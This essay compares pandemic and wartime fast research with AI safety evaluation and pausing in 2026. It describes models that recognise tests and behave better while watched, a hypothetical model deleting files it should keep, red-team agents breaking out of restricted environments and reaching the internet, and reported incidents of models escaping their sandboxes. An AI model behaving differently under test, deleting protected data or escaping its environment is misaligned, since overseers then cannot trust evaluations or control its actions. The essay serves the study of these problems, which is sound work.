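RECOVERY's investigators could write a protocol in four days because they copied a design from the 1980s. AI safety researchers have much less to copy. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development.

Wartime scientists invented operational research and sequential analysis under pressure, and Wald needed only a couple of days to see that shorter tests were possible. But he could prove that his method worked, and Coastal Command could see within months whether a new depth-charge setting sank more U-boats. Nobody can yet prove that an alignment method will keep working in a much more capable model, and its first real trial might come when a failure would do serious harm.

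AI may also speed up the invention of methods. The Institute for Progress, in a report on pacing AI, cites a project where Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety, with five to seven days each. The models achieved a 97% improvement and the humans 23%. This is encouraging, but the project had a score to improve, and where no score exists, faster research may only produce more results that nobody can check.

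Operation Warp Speed relied on decades of vaccine research. AI safety methods are still immature, which weakens the case for copying the program. Their immaturity is a reason to be careful before expanding any one approach, but also to develop the approaches quickly.

### Models that recognise a test

A virus behaves the same way inside a trial as outside it, but an AI model may behave differently during a test because it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Developers have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a task looks artificial. Counting such remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise tests, since a model can do so without writing it down.

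Suppose a model deletes files it should keep in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and makes no such deletions in them. The tester then sees deletions in only 1% of runs, a fifth of the real rate. Wald's test from the earlier example, which chooses between rates of 1% and 5%, would pick 1% about 97% of the time. More runs would make the tester surer of the wrong answer, because the error is in what the test measures, as it was when sick people volunteered for the Santa Clara survey.

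Evaluators can try to measure the effect by making some tests more realistic. If they randomly assign each task to an obviously artificial version or a realistic one, and the model recognises 40% of the realistic versions as tests, the rate of deletions in the realistic versions rises to 3%. Extending the line from 1% at 80% recognition through 3% at 40% gives 5% at zero recognition, which is the true rate. The evaluators would need roughly 800 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need a good estimate of how often the model recognised each version, and a reason to believe the line was straight.

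Another option is to study models in ordinary use, as regulators did when they monitored the public for rare vaccine side effects. A model is less likely to treat a real task as a test. But this approach reveals failures only after they have happened to someone.

The war is the closer comparison here, because the Germans adapted too. When U-boats began to detect British radar, analysts noticed because the aircraft's results got worse. But a model that learns to recognise tests makes its developer's results look better, so a falling rate of bad behaviour may be a warning sign.

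OpenAI has tested its safeguards against agents trying to beat them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how teams of agents, assigned to break out of restricted research environments, found unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between environments that were supposed to be separate. Because these agents were doing what OpenAI asked, the exercise shows what they could do but gives little evidence of what they would choose to do. It is still a better test of a safeguard than watching a model that may be behaving well because it suspects a test.

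Evaluation awareness undermines both randomised trials and sequential tests, because their error rates apply only to behaviour during the test. It also makes protocols prepared in advance less useful, since a published protocol may end up in a model's training data. These problems are reasons for more care, especially when a result is reassuring.

### Results that expire

Doctors can still use RECOVERY's result on dexamethasone, but a safety evaluation of an AI model may be out of date before the evaluators finish it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, lists the release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. RECOVERY took 99 days from the first draft of its protocol to its dexamethasone result. An equally quick study of Opus 5.5, started on its release day, would report on 30 December, seven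 weeks after the two newer models came out.

If people use a model for 120 days and an evaluation takes 99, the result can guide them for 21 days. If the evaluation takes 30 days, the result can guide them for 90, more than four times as long. So a model's short useful life is a strong reason to evaluate it quickly.

The best reply to this objection is that the virus changed too. Regeneron's antibody treatment helped some of RECOVERY's patients in the first year, but could not neutralise the Omicron variant that spread from late 2021. Dexamethasone kept working because it acts on the patient's immune system. Some AI safeguards may last for a similar reason. A restriction on internet access doesn't depend on the details of the model, although a more capable model may find a way around it. Chen and colleagues' training methods also held up on models several times larger than the ones they started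 with, which suggests that a method can remain useful after measurements of a particular model are out of date.

Under these conditions, large trials of a single model are much less useful, and so are living reviews that combine results from older models. A standing platform like REMAP-CAP becomes more useful, because evaluators can keep the tasks, software and staff ready and run the same tests on each new model.

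### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In the example at the start, a quick answer arrives four months early and either saves or costs 100 lives a month. Rearranging that formula gives the largest chance of error at which acting early still pays:

q = (B × G) / (B × G + H × C).

| Time until somebody corrects the error | Largest acceptable chance of error |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% |
| 2 years | 14% |
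| 10 years | 3% |
| Never | 0% |

Doctors stopped using hydroxychloroquine once the trial results were out, but some AI failures may be impossible to reverse. If somebody steals a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes it up, the developer can't get every copy back. The Institute for Progress also worries about "offense-dominant" abilities, such as designing dangerous viruses, which may spread faster than anyone can build defences. It says near-term policy should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.

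Many AI errors are much less serious than the release of a harmful drug. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, far faster than health authorities can recall a drug from thousands of pharmacies. Delay can also do irreversible harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that was cured only a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but still argues for slowing down so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

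The difference weakens the comparison most for emergency authorisation and for the practice of releasing something and then watching for rare side effects. It is a reason for developers to take more care before releasing a powerful model or removing a safeguard. Rough evidence may be enough to justify adding a safeguard, because the developer can usually remove it if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

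### A deadline that nobody can see

By April 2020, people could see without a forecast that hospitals were filling up, whereas AI researchers disagree even about whether progress is speeding up now. The Institute for Progress reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that METR found in November that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Both findings could be right, because Epoch's data are older and gains inside one company may take time to appear in public benchmarks.

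Forecasts of when AI research will be automated differ by years. The Institute for Progress cites leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic who predict full automation by 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI does more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. Suppose a careful study would be worth 100 if it finished before automation and nothing if it didn't, while a rough study would be worth 40 either way. The careful study is the better choice only if it has more than a 40% chance of finishing in time. People who trust the earlier date would put that chance below 40%, while people who trust the later one would put it well above.

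Wartime analysts did not know how long the war would last either, so they leaned towards convoys, which would be the smaller mistake if they guessed wrong. The Institute for Progress applies a similar rule to AI policy, preferring measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous. COVID-19 was also less obvious at first than it looks now, a point made in the 2020 exchange.

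An uncertain deadline justifies speed only in proportion to the chance that it comes early. The uncertainty also makes it hard to copy Warp Speed's accounting, which put a price on each day saved, because nobody can put a price on finishing an alignment method a month early without knowing when people will need it.

### Rivals instead of one health service

During the pandemic, the British government could tell hospitals which trials to prioritise, and wartime operational researchers reported to the officer who gave the orders. AI safety researchers have no such authority to turn to, because rival companies hold the models, the computers and most of the data. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. OpenAI says it is making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards.

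Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks competition can also spread good practice. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and he admits that leading the field to gain such influence speeds the field up.

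Pandemic research was less unified than the comparison with RECOVERY suggests. Most early drug trials were small and uncoordinated. Operation Warp Speed got rival vaccine companies to use shared trial sites and harmonised protocols because the government was paying for much of the work and could set conditions. Competing companies can therefore share a protocol, but someone needs the money or legal power to insist on it. Without that, it is very hard to run a platform trial across companies or to set up an independent committee with the access that RECOVERY's had. This is a reason to compare companies' claims carefully and to set up shared arrangements quickly.

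### Pausing the hazard

AI developers can stop training a model, as one reader pointed out in 2020, whereas lockdowns could only slow the virus. Two developers temporarily stopped training a model in 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Frontier training | An unreleased model escaped its restricted environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access |
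| November to at least January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to the company |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during the August pause. In September it used the time to have its agents attack its defences, then repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times adds that METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the separate weaknesses they had reported. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a failure. The reader who was fairly relaxed about a slow takeoff in 2020 wrote that they would be pessimistic if safety depended on noticing failures in powerful systems and then mobilising quickly.

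Anthropic's six-week delay comes before any known failure. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment before starting pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

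Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk.

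The delay may also slow AI progress very little. Using a model of AI development, Lifland estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the company can start pretraining later with better methods. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Lifland expects this rule to matter more if Anthropic keeps it throughout a period of rapid progress, because the wait applies to every new model.

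| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and the second row is based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

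A pause can do more than delay capabilities. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. In six weeks, 100 people do about 12 person-years of work. If they work on the right problems, that could be worth more than three extra days.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes slowing down is necessary but stopping is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei says American companies lead Chinese ones. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.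 He would resume only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible.

The strongest argument for more care from AI developers is that they can pause. Doctors in March 2020 had to treat patients whether or not a trial had finished, so they had a reason to act on weak evidence. A company that is unsure about a model can hold it back until the tests are done, although it would lose revenue and market position and delay the model's benefits. This weakens the case for emergency authorisation, which assumes that harm will continue during any delay.

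Most safety researchers can't make that choice. A researcher at a university or a small non-profit has about as little control over the training schedule at OpenAI or Anthropic as a hospital doctor had over the virus. Even the 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, all employees of the companies that build these models, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.
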